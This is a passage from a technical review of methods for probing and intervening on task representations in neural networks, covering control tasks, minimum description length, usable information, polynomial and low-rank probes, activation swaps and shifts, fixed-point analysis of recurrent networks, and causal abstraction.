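Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, encountered this problem with networks that predict the properties of molecules. Steier wanted to measure how much information their representations contain about a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) apart from its composition (which elements it contains, and in what proportions). Steier described each molecule's composition with six numbers, predicted the representation from them by least squares, and subtracted the prediction. The probe was then given only the remainder.

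As a check, Steier probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, had an R² of about −0.003. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the model. A researcher who measured geometry with the trees alone would have mistaken a lot of information about composition for information about geometry.

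The trees did not invent this signal. Least squares removes only the linear traces of composition, and, as Steier explains, the trees could exploit the nonlinear ones that remained. Suppose c is uniform on [−1, 1] and r = (c, c², c³). Subtracting the best linear prediction from c leaves

(0, c² − 1/3, c³ − 0.6c).

Neither of the last two coordinates correlates with c, so a linear probe on them scores 0. But a nonlinear probe can compute c² from the middle coordinate and then divide the last coordinate, c³ − 0.6c, by c² − 0.6 to recover c. This works for every value except c = ±√0.6, where the divisor is 0.

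The ridge probe was bound to score about zero because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, and the subtraction makes the remainder uncorrelated with those fractions. Steier recommends linear probes for such remainders, which makes sense if the question is what a linear readout could use, but the score doesn't show that the remainder has no information about composition. The same limit applies when subtracting the effect of prompt format from r before probing for the task.

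### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how easily a probe learns labels that have nothing to do with the property. They called learning such labels a *control task*, where "task" means the probe's labelling job, not something the network does. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control, they randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe on the result. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

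| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so it mostly helped the probe memorise words. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

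This corrects for memorisation, though not perfectly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels create an unnatural problem that is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

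A more serious gap is that a probe can find the real labels by a shortcut that does not work for random ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) showed in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that a small probe could identify the next word from a single word's vector in the language model BERT with up to 62% accuracy, and the previous word with up to 51%. A probe might therefore work out a word's grammatical role from its neighbours, even if the model had never represented that role. Similarly, if r keeps traces of the French words in a prompt, a probe can identify "translate into French" from them, even if the network has not inferred the task.

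Researchers still use the original method, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. A better approach is to design the control around a suspected shortcut, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes predict which of a model's hidden states lead to success, and they could score well just by detecting a state's position and predicting the success rate there. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels.

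Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The real probes beat this control in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. A similar control for task vectors would shuffle the task parameters among prompts of the same format.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. To put a price on the effort, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the representations rᵢ and their labels yᵢ, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With K equally likely labels and no probe, n labels cost n log₂ K bits. If both of them have a probe that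 gives label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ|rᵢ), the cost falls to

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|rᵢ).

But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so its cost has to count too. Voita and Titov include it in two ways. In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights θ along with the labels. The total is

KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ),

where α is a distribution over weights that both agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, a measure of how far β has moved from α, is the price of the weights. It is lower when the weights need little precision.

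In the *online code*, Alice never sends any weights. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on up to tₛ = n. The total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its representations),

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds, and that a trained probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9, which costs 0.15 bits per label. If the probe gets there after 100 labels, the total is about 100 + 137 = 237 bits. If it needs 500, the total is about 576 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

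Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo. On the layer below the two that Hewitt and Liang compared, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length, measured with an online code, was much longer for the random tags (302 against 173 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. For the grammatical type of a phrase, accuracy was 86.4% on a trained layer and 77.6% on a randomly initialized one, while the description lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

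The online code would also capture the advantage that Gomezjurado Gonzalez found in the Collatz experiments, where a decoder needed far fewer examples on a trained encoder than on a random one. The shortcut problem remains, because a probe can also learn easily from traces of a prompt's words. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that no theory establishes how small a probe must be, or how few examples it must be given, to be unable to learn the labelling by itself.

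### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information measures everything that r reveals about a property, whatever it takes to extract it. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its contents as the decrypted one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead fix a family V of predictors and count only what some member of V can extract. Let H_V(Y|r) be the lowest average value of −log f(Y|r) that any predictor f in V achieves, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest value without access to r. The *usable information* is

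I_V(r → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|r).

R² is a special case. If V contains Gaussian predictions with mean Wr + b and a variance of 1/2 in every direction, then −log f is the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference, leaving the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear probe, which equals R² times the variance. For the multiplication tasks on a 342° arc, the variance of a is 1/3 and R² is 0.69, so the usable information is 0.23 for the linear family and the full 1/3 for a family that can compute angles.

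The definition allows computation to create usable information, as decryption does. The layers of a network can also be described as creating usable information, even though they can never add mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from a finite sample approaches the true value at a rate that depends on how complex V is. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this idea to compare representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

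The theory leaves the choice of V open. For a task representation, the natural family is the set of functions the reader F can compute, since the encoder only has to make r useful to F. With a hypernetwork, this family contains many nonlinear functions, so a linear probe may underestimate the information available to the reader. But a probe as powerful as the reader could extract information that the actual reader ignores.

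### Why polynomials

Lee and Kondor derive a family of probes from two requirements. The first is stability, so a property that is accessible in one network should be accessible in any network that differs only by an affine change of coordinates. If f(r) is an allowed probe, f(Ar + b) must therefore be allowed too, for every invertible A and every b. The second is that the probes be shallow, meaning they are all weighted sums of the same finite list of continuous functions. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only families that meet both requirements consist of *all* polynomials up to some fixed degree ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1.

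The proof uses the different affine maps in turn.

1. Shifting r by a constant must not lead out of the family. For a finite list of functions, this implies that derivatives stay in the family as well, and the only functions that allow this are sums of terms p(r)e^(μ·r), where p is a polynomial and μ may be complex. Sines and cosines still qualify, because sin(r + b) = cos b sin r + sin b cos r.
2. Multiplying r by t turns e^(μ·r) into e^(tμ·r). Unless μ is zero, different values of t give infinitely many independent functions, and no finite list can produce them all. A family with sin r would also need sin 2r, sin 3r and so on. Only polynomials are left.
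3. If f has parts f₀, f₁, f₂, … of degree 0, 1, 2, …, then f(tr) = f₀ + tf₁ + t²f₂ + …. Enough different values of t give equations that can be solved for each part, so every part is in the family.
4. Mixing coordinates produces all the other terms of the highest degree. Replacing r₁ with r₁ + sr₂, for example, turns r₁² into r₁² + 2sr₁r₂ + s²r₂², which brings in r₁r₂ and r₂².
5. Differentiating these terms gives all the terms of lower degree.

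The resulting family of probes depends on how the second requirement defines "shallow". A neural probe with ten hidden units is also stable under affine changes, because its first layer can absorb A and b. The theorem excludes it because the sum of two such probes generally needs twenty hidden units. Defining shallowness by the number of units would lead to a different family.

### Low-rank probes and an agreement test

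A polynomial of degree ℓ in d dimensions has (d + ℓ)!/(d! ℓ!) coefficients. A degree-2 polynomial therefore has 131,841 coefficients when d is 512, and about 13 million when d is 5,120, as in one of the larger models Lee and Kondor used. At 512 dimensions, their full degree-2 probe took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. At 768 dimensions, the full degree-2 probe exceeded their computing budget.

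They therefore recommend *low-rank* probes, which use only a few products:

f(r) = Σⱼ αⱼ(uⱼ·r + aⱼ)(vⱼ·r + bⱼ) + w·r + w₀.

With R products, such a probe has (2R + 1)(d + 1) + R parameters. For R = 1, that is 1,540 at 512 dimensions and 15,364 at 5,120. A single product is enough for the r₁r₂ example. A change of coordinates turns each uⱼ into Aᵀuⱼ and leaves R the same. Keeping only a few of the terms rᵢrₖ would also reduce the number of parameters, but a change of coordinates can turn one term into three, as in step 4. Strictly, low-rank probes fail the second demand too, because the sum of two rank-1 probes usually has rank 2. They are a convenient subset of the family identified by the theorem.

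Lee and Kondor tested them on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second probe. The table shows the AUROC of that second probe, along with two probes that read the raw activations of both words. (A bilinear probe also sees the product of each pair of matching coordinates.)

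| Model | Linear, on scores | Full degree 2, on scores | Rank 1, on scores | Linear, on activations | Bilinear, on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.639 | 0.694 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.636 | 0.723 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full degree-2 probe, which overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training data.

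These gains reveal little about how Pythia represents agreement. To rule out other cues, Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from *different* sentences, so the model had never processed them together and could not have computed whether they agree. Pythia represented the number of each word, and the probe multiplied the two. Number itself was no easier to decode with a nonlinear probe. In Pythia-70M, a full degree-2 probe identified singular and plural with 91.7% balanced accuracy and a linear probe with 91.9%.

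A related experiment confirms that the required degree can depend on the label itself. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, decoded the three truth values linearly, and looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that could compute each label from those values. The degree was 1 for "A and B", 2 for the exclusive-or of A and B, and 3 for the parity of all three, at every layer they tested. To learn how tasks are laid out, a researcher has to apply the polynomial directly to r.

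### Polynomials and nonlinear readers

The first demand rests on the theorem about linear readouts, but the network reads a task representation nonlinearly, so the representations in two equivalent networks can also differ by a nonlinear map g. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier theorems in support of linear representations. Those theorems assume a linear map from the representation to the output, but other papers cite them for intermediate layers.

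A probe family that is stable under every invertible g and contains the function r₁ must also contain r₁ + r₁³. Applying the same change again raises the degree to 9, then 27, without end. Only constants avoid this, and a constant probe detects nothing. No shallow family can therefore be independent of the layout in the way that polynomials are independent of an affine change.

Fewer changes are possible in other places. Just before a ReLU, for example, the only linear changes that can pass through are reorderings and positive rescalings of the units. Weighted sums of the functions max(rᵢ, 0) are stable under these changes, and they are not polynomials. So the theorem does not make low-degree polynomials the right choice for task vectors, though they are a reasonable one because they are simple, easy to compare and unaffected by an affine change of coordinates.

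### A procedure for task representations

1. **Hold out whole tasks.** Suppose a network represents "add 1" to "add 10" by ten tight clusters in random places. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, even a linear probe can assign any ten numbers to ten clusters, so it will score almost perfectly on new prompts for the same tasks. If it trains on eight of the tasks, it has no basis for predicting the other two. This split also takes care of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do better than chance on random labels only for words that it met in training, and with held-out tasks there are none.

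2. **Compare degrees on the same split.** Fit the mean, a linear probe and low-rank probes of degree 2 and 3, and use a separate set of validation tasks to choose the rank and the penalty on large weights. Count tasks, not prompts, when judging whether there is enough data. For the polynomial network, with 2,260 training polynomials and 512 dimensions, a rank-1 probe has 1,540 parameters per coefficient, while a full degree-2 probe would have 131,841.

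3. **Repeat the fits on an untrained encoder.** The probes must have the same degrees, ranks and training tasks, because a flexible probe can gain more from random features than a linear one does.

4. **Repeat them on the input alone.** Lee and Kondor trained a classifier on word counts, with no access to a model, to detect attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. Its AUROC was 0.981, slightly above the 0.974 of a probe on a language model's activations. Every positive test example contained at least one of the 50 most telling words. For the polynomial network, the input is the 50 examples, which normally determine all 15 coefficients, so a sufficiently flexible probe could recover them without any encoder. Only an improvement over the same probe on the raw examples is evidence that the encoder made them easier to read.

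5. **Look at how the score changes with degree.** For multiplication tasks on the 342° arc, the best R² is 0.69 at degree 1, 0.86 at degree 2 and 0.92 at degree 3. It keeps creeping up because no polynomial in the two coordinates equals the angle. On the ten-turn spiral it jumps from 0.006 to over 0.98 at degree 2, because r₁² + r₂² gives the squared distance from the centre, which is almost a linear function of the parameter. A jump of this kind on held-out tasks, well above both baselines, is good evidence of a nonlinear layout. Low scores at every degree do not mean that r lacks the task parameters, since a layout can be too intricate for any of these probes and still suit the reader.

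## Testing what a representation does

Fitting a probe of any degree uses the vectors r and the task parameters but not the reader F. To learn how r affects behaviour, a researcher has to give F a chosen vector and measure the output. Several methods do this without assuming that tasks lie along lines, although each makes other assumptions.

### Swaps and shifts

In a swap, the researcher runs the network on an input x but replaces r with the representation r′ of another task. If r determines the task, the network should output what the other task requires for x. Because a swap replaces all of r at once, it works however r encodes the task, even if the encoding is encrypted. Hendel and colleagues performed a swap when they inserted a "to upper case" vector into a run whose prompt contained examples of "next letter".

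In a shift, the researcher adds a vector to r to test one direction. Lampinen and colleagues used shifts to check whether a feature that explains little variance still controls the output. They worked in the last hidden layer of the network that outputs an easy and a hard feature, where the easy one explains about ten times as much variance as the hard one. For each feature, they used regression to predict the layer's activity when the feature is present and when it is absent, and subtracted one prediction from the other. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector for every test input.

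Shifting along the hard feature's vector flipped the network's labels for the hard feature and left its labels for the easy feature unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Shifting along the easy feature's vector flipped all the easy labels and none of the hard ones. The hard feature's direction had less variance, but much smaller shifts along it were enough to flip the labels. Ranking the two directions by variance would therefore give the wrong order for their influence per unit of distance.

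This test took place just before a linear readout. If w is the readout's weight vector for a feature, shifting the activity h by αv changes that feature's score by α(w·v), whatever h was. With a nonlinear reader, the same shift can have different effects on different vectors, as adding (0, 2) did in the r₁r₂ example. Averaging the effect over many prompts can hide these differences, so it is better to report it separately for each starting vector.

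An intervention can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. Davidson and colleagues added their function vectors about a third of the way through each model. This depth seems to have worked poorly for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy rose when they chose the best layer for each model. A weak effect at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a vector does not specify the task.

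### Distance measured in outputs

Swaps suggest a way to compare representations without using straight-line distance. We can give the reader the same inputs with r and with r′, and measure how much the outputs differ:

d(r, r′)² = E‖F(r, x) − F(r′, x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs x. If d is 0, the two vectors are equivalent, at least for the inputs in the average.

If F = r₁r₂x and E[x²] = 1, the distance d is |r₁r₂ − r′₁r′₂|. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are then 0 apart, and each is 2 away from both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Representational similarity analysis gave a correlation of −1 for these four vectors when it used straight-line distance, but it gives 1 when it uses d.

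Curvature also disappears when distance is measured between outputs. For the multiplication tasks on an arc, the distance between tasks a and a′ is |a − a′| times the typical size of x, as if the tasks lay on a line. This follows from the reparameterisation argument, because a reader that undoes the rearrangement gives the same outputs and so leaves every distance unchanged.

The same property means that d cannot show how the encoder arranges tasks. Two networks that perform every task perfectly have identical distances between tasks, even if their encoders arrange the tasks differently. The distance is useful for finding equivalent vectors, for judging whether a transformed or averaged vector still performs its task, and for measuring how much an error in r matters.

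### Sensitivity to small changes

For a small change δ, we can replace the reader with its linear approximation. Let J be the derivative of F(r, x) with respect to r, a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each coordinate of r. Then

F(r + δ, x) ≈ F(r, x) + Jδ,

and substituting this into the distance gives

d(r, r + δ)² ≈ E‖Jδ‖² = δᵀG(r)δ, where G(r) = E[JᵀJ].

The matrix G(r) summarises how sensitive the task is to small changes in r in every direction. Moving r along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue changes the task quickly, while moving it along one with an eigenvalue of 0 leaves the task unchanged to first order.

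In the example, J = (r₂x, r₁x), so with E[x²] = 1

G(r) = [r₂², r₁r₂; r₁r₂, r₁²],

where the semicolon separates the rows. At (1, 1) every entry is 1. The eigenvalues are 2, for the direction (1, 1), and 0, for the direction (1, −1). Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) changes the multiplier from 1 to 1.21, while moving to (1.1, 0.9) changes it only to 0.99.

At (1, −1) the two directions exchange roles. Now (1, 1) has the eigenvalue 0 and (1, −1) has the eigenvalue 2. No single direction in this network is "the task direction", which is why a linear probe fails. If the reader were linear in r, J would not depend on r, and G would be the same everywhere. A matrix that varies between tasks therefore proves that the reader is nonlinear. (A constant matrix does not prove the opposite, because a reader can turn at a steady rate as r changes.)

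G(r) can also show that the reader doesn't use a property that a probe decodes. Suppose one coordinate of r records the language of the prompt, and F doesn't depend on that coordinate. A probe can recover the language perfectly, but the column of J for that coordinate is 0, and so are the corresponding row and column of G.

The sizes of G's eigenvalues depend on the coordinates used for r. If we multiply a coordinate of r by 10 and have the reader divide it by 10, the entry of G for that coordinate falls by a factor of 100, although the behaviour is unchanged. But any invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of zero eigenvalues, and so the number of independent ways a small change in r can alter the task.

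### Inputs and range

Both measures depend on which inputs go into the average. The polynomials x and x² are equal at 0 and 1, so they would appear equivalent in a test that used only those inputs. For x uniform between 0 and 1, they are 0.18 apart, and for x uniform between −1 and 1, they are 0.73 apart. The test inputs should therefore match those on which the task matters, and a claim that two vectors are equivalent should hold on inputs that the researcher did not use to find them. When outputs vary widely in size, the largest ones dominate the average. For a language model, comparing the probabilities of possible answers therefore makes more sense than comparing the raw scores.

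A small step in some direction may be harmless when a longer one is not. For example, a step of (1, −1) from (1, 1) leads to (2, 0), where the network multiplies by 0. G can also miss an abrupt switch between tasks. If a reader capitalises below a threshold and translates above it, G is 0 on both sides, even though r decides which task the network performs. The full distance d would detect the switch, so it helps to compute d between actual task vectors as well as G around each one.

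Changing r can also move it outside its normal range. Training shapes how the reader responds to vectors that the encoder produces, but does not directly constrain its response to others. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, most directions lead away from anything the encoder would produce. A large eigenvalue in such a direction shows that the reader could respond to a change there, but not that the network ever uses that direction. One remedy is to compute δᵀG(r)δ only for differences δ between vectors that the encoder actually produced for similar tasks.

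### Optimising r with frozen weights

A researcher can also search for a vector r that makes the network perform a chosen task. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only r to reduce the error of F(r, x) on examples of the task. Lampinen and McClelland used this method to teach a trained network new tasks. The network learned much faster and made far fewer errors along the way when the search began from a vector that a meta-mapping had produced.

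Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They studied recurrent networks, which update an internal state over time, on 15 tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to animals. Each task has its own vector, which the network adds to its units' input throughout a trial. In the task MemoryAnti, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay and then outputs the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on the other 14 tasks, froze them, and then trained only a new task vector for MemoryAnti.

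The networks learned the task. Pretraining on only two tasks, one that required an opposite response and one that required memory, worked about as well as pretraining on all 14. When none of the pretraining tasks required an opposite response, learning was slow and varied between networks. Without any pretraining, it was even slower or failed. Two tasks that involve comparing two stimuli were harder to learn this way than by training the whole network. A failed search can therefore mean either that the optimiser missed the vector or that the reader has no vector for the task.

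These studies searched for one good vector per task. Researchers could extend the procedure to map equivalent representations of a task by running the search from many starting points and comparing the results.

The r₁r₂ example shows what such a search might find. For the task "multiply by 1", the error is (r₁r₂ − 1)², and gradient descent with small steps keeps r₁² − r₂² constant. Starting from (2, 1), it ends near (1.82, 0.55). Starting from (1.1, −1), it ends near (1.05, 0.95), but from (1, −1.1) it ends near (−0.95, −1.05). Although the last two starting points are only 0.14 apart, their solutions are 2.83 apart, on opposite branches of r₁r₂ = 1. A search starting at (1, −1) gets stuck at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero.

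A useful version of the search would have four steps:

1. Start from the encoder's own vectors for several tasks, from their average, and from random vectors of a similar length.
2. Keep the solutions whose outputs match the task on new inputs.
3. Measure the error along the straight line between each pair of solutions. If it stays low, averaging those two vectors is safe. For the two solutions on opposite branches, the midpoint multiplies by almost 0.
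4. Check how far each solution lies from the vectors that the encoder produces for the same task.

The last step matters because the search shows which vectors would work for the reader, while a linear probe depends on the vectors the encoder produces. Finding several solutions proves that the reader's map from vectors to tasks is many-to-one, but reaching the same solution from every starting point does not rule out others.

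### Fixed points and shared motifs

Knowing that a vector selects a task leaves open how the network carries the task out. In a recurrent network, researchers can often answer this by studying how the state h changes. Leaving out noise, the networks of Driscoll and colleagues follow the equation

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + r + s),

where τ sets the speed of change, W holds the connections between units, r is the task vector and s collects the other inputs. A *fixed point* is a state at which the right-hand side is 0, so that the network stays where it is. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable, and if some of them move away, it is unstable.

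A network with a single unit shows how r can change the computation. Let dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h + r). When r is 0, there are stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. The unit settles at the stable point on its side of 0, so it stores the sign of its starting value. When r exceeds about 0.53, only one fixed point is left, and the unit settles there wherever it starts. Moving r from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore removes the memory, while moving it from 0 to 0.2 changes the computation very little. A linear probe for r would register the two changes as equal.

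This method suits the 15 tasks well because, as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* points out, their inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial. Each phase therefore has its own set of fixed points. In MemoryPro, where the network has to remember a direction during a delay and then respond in it, Driscoll and colleagues found a ring of fixed points. During the delay, the state rests at the point on the ring that corresponds to the remembered direction, and the ring lies in a plane that does not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the state's position on it drives the response.

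To test whether two tasks share such a structure, Driscoll and colleagues moved the input in small steps from one task's vector to the other's and tracked the fixed points. Between MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the relevant fixed points moved smoothly, without appearing or disappearing. The task vector shifts an unstable fixed point, which sends the state towards a different place for the same stimulus, and afterwards both tasks use the same memory ring. The researchers call a reusable structure of this kind a *dynamical motif*. Even networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise shared motifs, so limited capacity does not explain the sharing.

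Silencing the cluster of units that turns the ring towards the output harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. It hardly affected how the network handled the stimulus in those tasks, which is good evidence that the motif has a specific function.

The analysis also shows that r does not always determine the computation by itself. In MemoryPro, the network receives the same inputs before the stimulus appears as during the delay, so the fixed points are identical in both periods. But before the stimulus, the state starts in a different place and settles at a point in the centre of the ring instead of on the ring. Swapping task vectors halfway through a trial would therefore test the combined effect of r and the current state.

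Fixed-point analysis can support a claim that two tasks share something much better than a claim that they share nothing, because even if a fixed point disappears on the straight path between two task vectors, another path might still connect the tasks smoothly. The method also misses computations that depend on constantly changing inputs or on repeating cycles. It does not yet explain a result that favours linear tools, either. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear combination of task vectors made a network perform a new task without training, and they describe the reason as an open question.

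*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) applies a sensitivity analysis related to G(r) to a 256-unit network trained on the same family of tasks. Hazelden perturbs the network's activity at one moment and calculates the first-order effect on its activity at each later moment by multiplying the derivatives of the steps in between. G(r) instead perturbs the task vector and measures outputs.

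Changing a system's state can reveal differences that observing its activity cannot. Suppose one system shrinks x to 0.9x and y to 0.5y at each step, and a second does the same but also adds the current y to x. Their matrices have the same eigenvalues, and if both start with the same x and y = 0, they follow exactly the same path, so observing their activity would never distinguish them. But adding 1 to y raises x by 1 after one step and 1.4 after two in the second system, and has no effect on x in the first.

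For the 15 tasks, Hazelden tested how well similarity between these responses identified task phases already known to share motifs. The AUROC was 0.920, compared with 0.852 for similarity of the activity itself and 0.941 for a measure based on how much each unit's activity varies, like the one Driscoll and colleagues used. Shuffling the labels while keeping the timing of the phases still gave 0.812, so timing accounts for a good part of the score. Hazelden therefore presents the method as a complement to the analysis of activity. The method does add information about timing. After training, 35% of the response in MemoryPro spanned long intervals, compared with 2% in a task that requires an immediate answer. Before training, the share was about 0.05% in both.

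### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a more ambitious claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. For the polynomials, the algorithm might store the constant term in one variable and the remaining coefficients in another. A researcher would replace only the constant-term part of the vector for 2 + 3y with the corresponding part of the vector for 5 + x². If the network carries out this algorithm, it should now compute 5 + 3y.

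Researchers can swap a whole task vector without assuming anything about its layout, but to swap only one part, they need a way to find it. The usual method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the invertible map φ for these swaps from examples. Training adjusts φ until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The score is the share of new swaps for which the two outputs match.

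The main objection to this score is a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which implies that a match means little if φ can be any invertible function. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, each hidden layer retains all the information about the input, each output can be produced by some hidden state, the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the network solves the task. Roughly, since the hidden state identifies the input, φ can compute the algorithm's variable and place it in its own coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to a hidden state that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that φ and φ⁻¹ perform.

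Their experiments show how much the conclusion can depend on the map. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The experiments tested how well the network matched an algorithm that first compares the items within each pair. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stores those comparisons separately. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

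One reply is that a match must generalise. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' language-model maps scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. An account of how a model tracks people in a sentence should not depend on their names. For task representations, the equivalent test would be to fit φ on some tasks and swap vectors from others.

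Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They argue that even a very contorted map provides real control over the network, since it specifies which internal changes will produce which results. They therefore keep a minimal sense of "implements" in which the match counts. The match may still lack explanatory value, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works does little to help with such predictions. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps do help to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as when a price appears in another currency.

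This reply is persuasive, but it means that a high score for swaps is no longer enough. Researchers also have to show that their predictions succeed outside the data used to fit the map. The reply also doesn't settle which kind of map to use. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is linearly encoded, and otherwise balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy. They found that linear maps tracked a language model's progress during training more closely than flexible maps did, but they could not give a formal reason to prefer the linear ones.

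### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working variable. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the rest of the network ignores it. The second, n, makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and it is −1 for both words. We can also describe the state by g and n − g, which is an invertible linear change of coordinates. If we copy g from "woman" to "man" and keep n − g at its value for "man", which is 0, we get g = 1 and n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap seems to show that gender controls the number of the verb, although gender has no effect on it.

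The researchers produced the same effect in a real language model, Pythia-1B, and found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for addition has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Transferring this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, to 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates made the transfers succeed.

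Two checks showed that the model probably does not add this way. The first was to move the state to many points in the two-dimensional plane and record the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed by 10 only along the perpendicular direction. By contrast, for a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The second check was to remove the plane. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

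These results also matter for experiments that shift task representations, because a difference vector may combine a direction that only distinguishes two tasks' prompts with another that happens to steer the output. Checking that the shifted vector stays in its normal range may not reveal this, since the model can reach the new state naturally from other inputs. A better test is to remove the direction when the prompt specifies the task in the ordinary way. Yan and colleagues' small transformers passed a test of this kind, since suppressing their task vectors destroyed the benefit of context on the tasks they had learned.

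Researchers disagree about which interventions count as misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is an illusion if it relies on a direction that the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues avoid the dispute by requiring only that the two directions be causally unrelated. But they have no general definition of "causally unrelated" for a neural network, so the judgement still depends partly on what the researcher already knows about the task.

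### Comparison of methods

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumption | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap whole task vectors | Does r determine the task? | The researcher has found where r is | A swap at the wrong layer has no effect |
| Shift along a direction | Does this direction change the task? | The shifted vector is one the reader can handle | The direction joins two unrelated ones, or works from some starting vectors only |
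| Behavioural distance d | Do two vectors perform the same task? | The test inputs represent the task | Different tasks look equivalent on too narrow a set of inputs |
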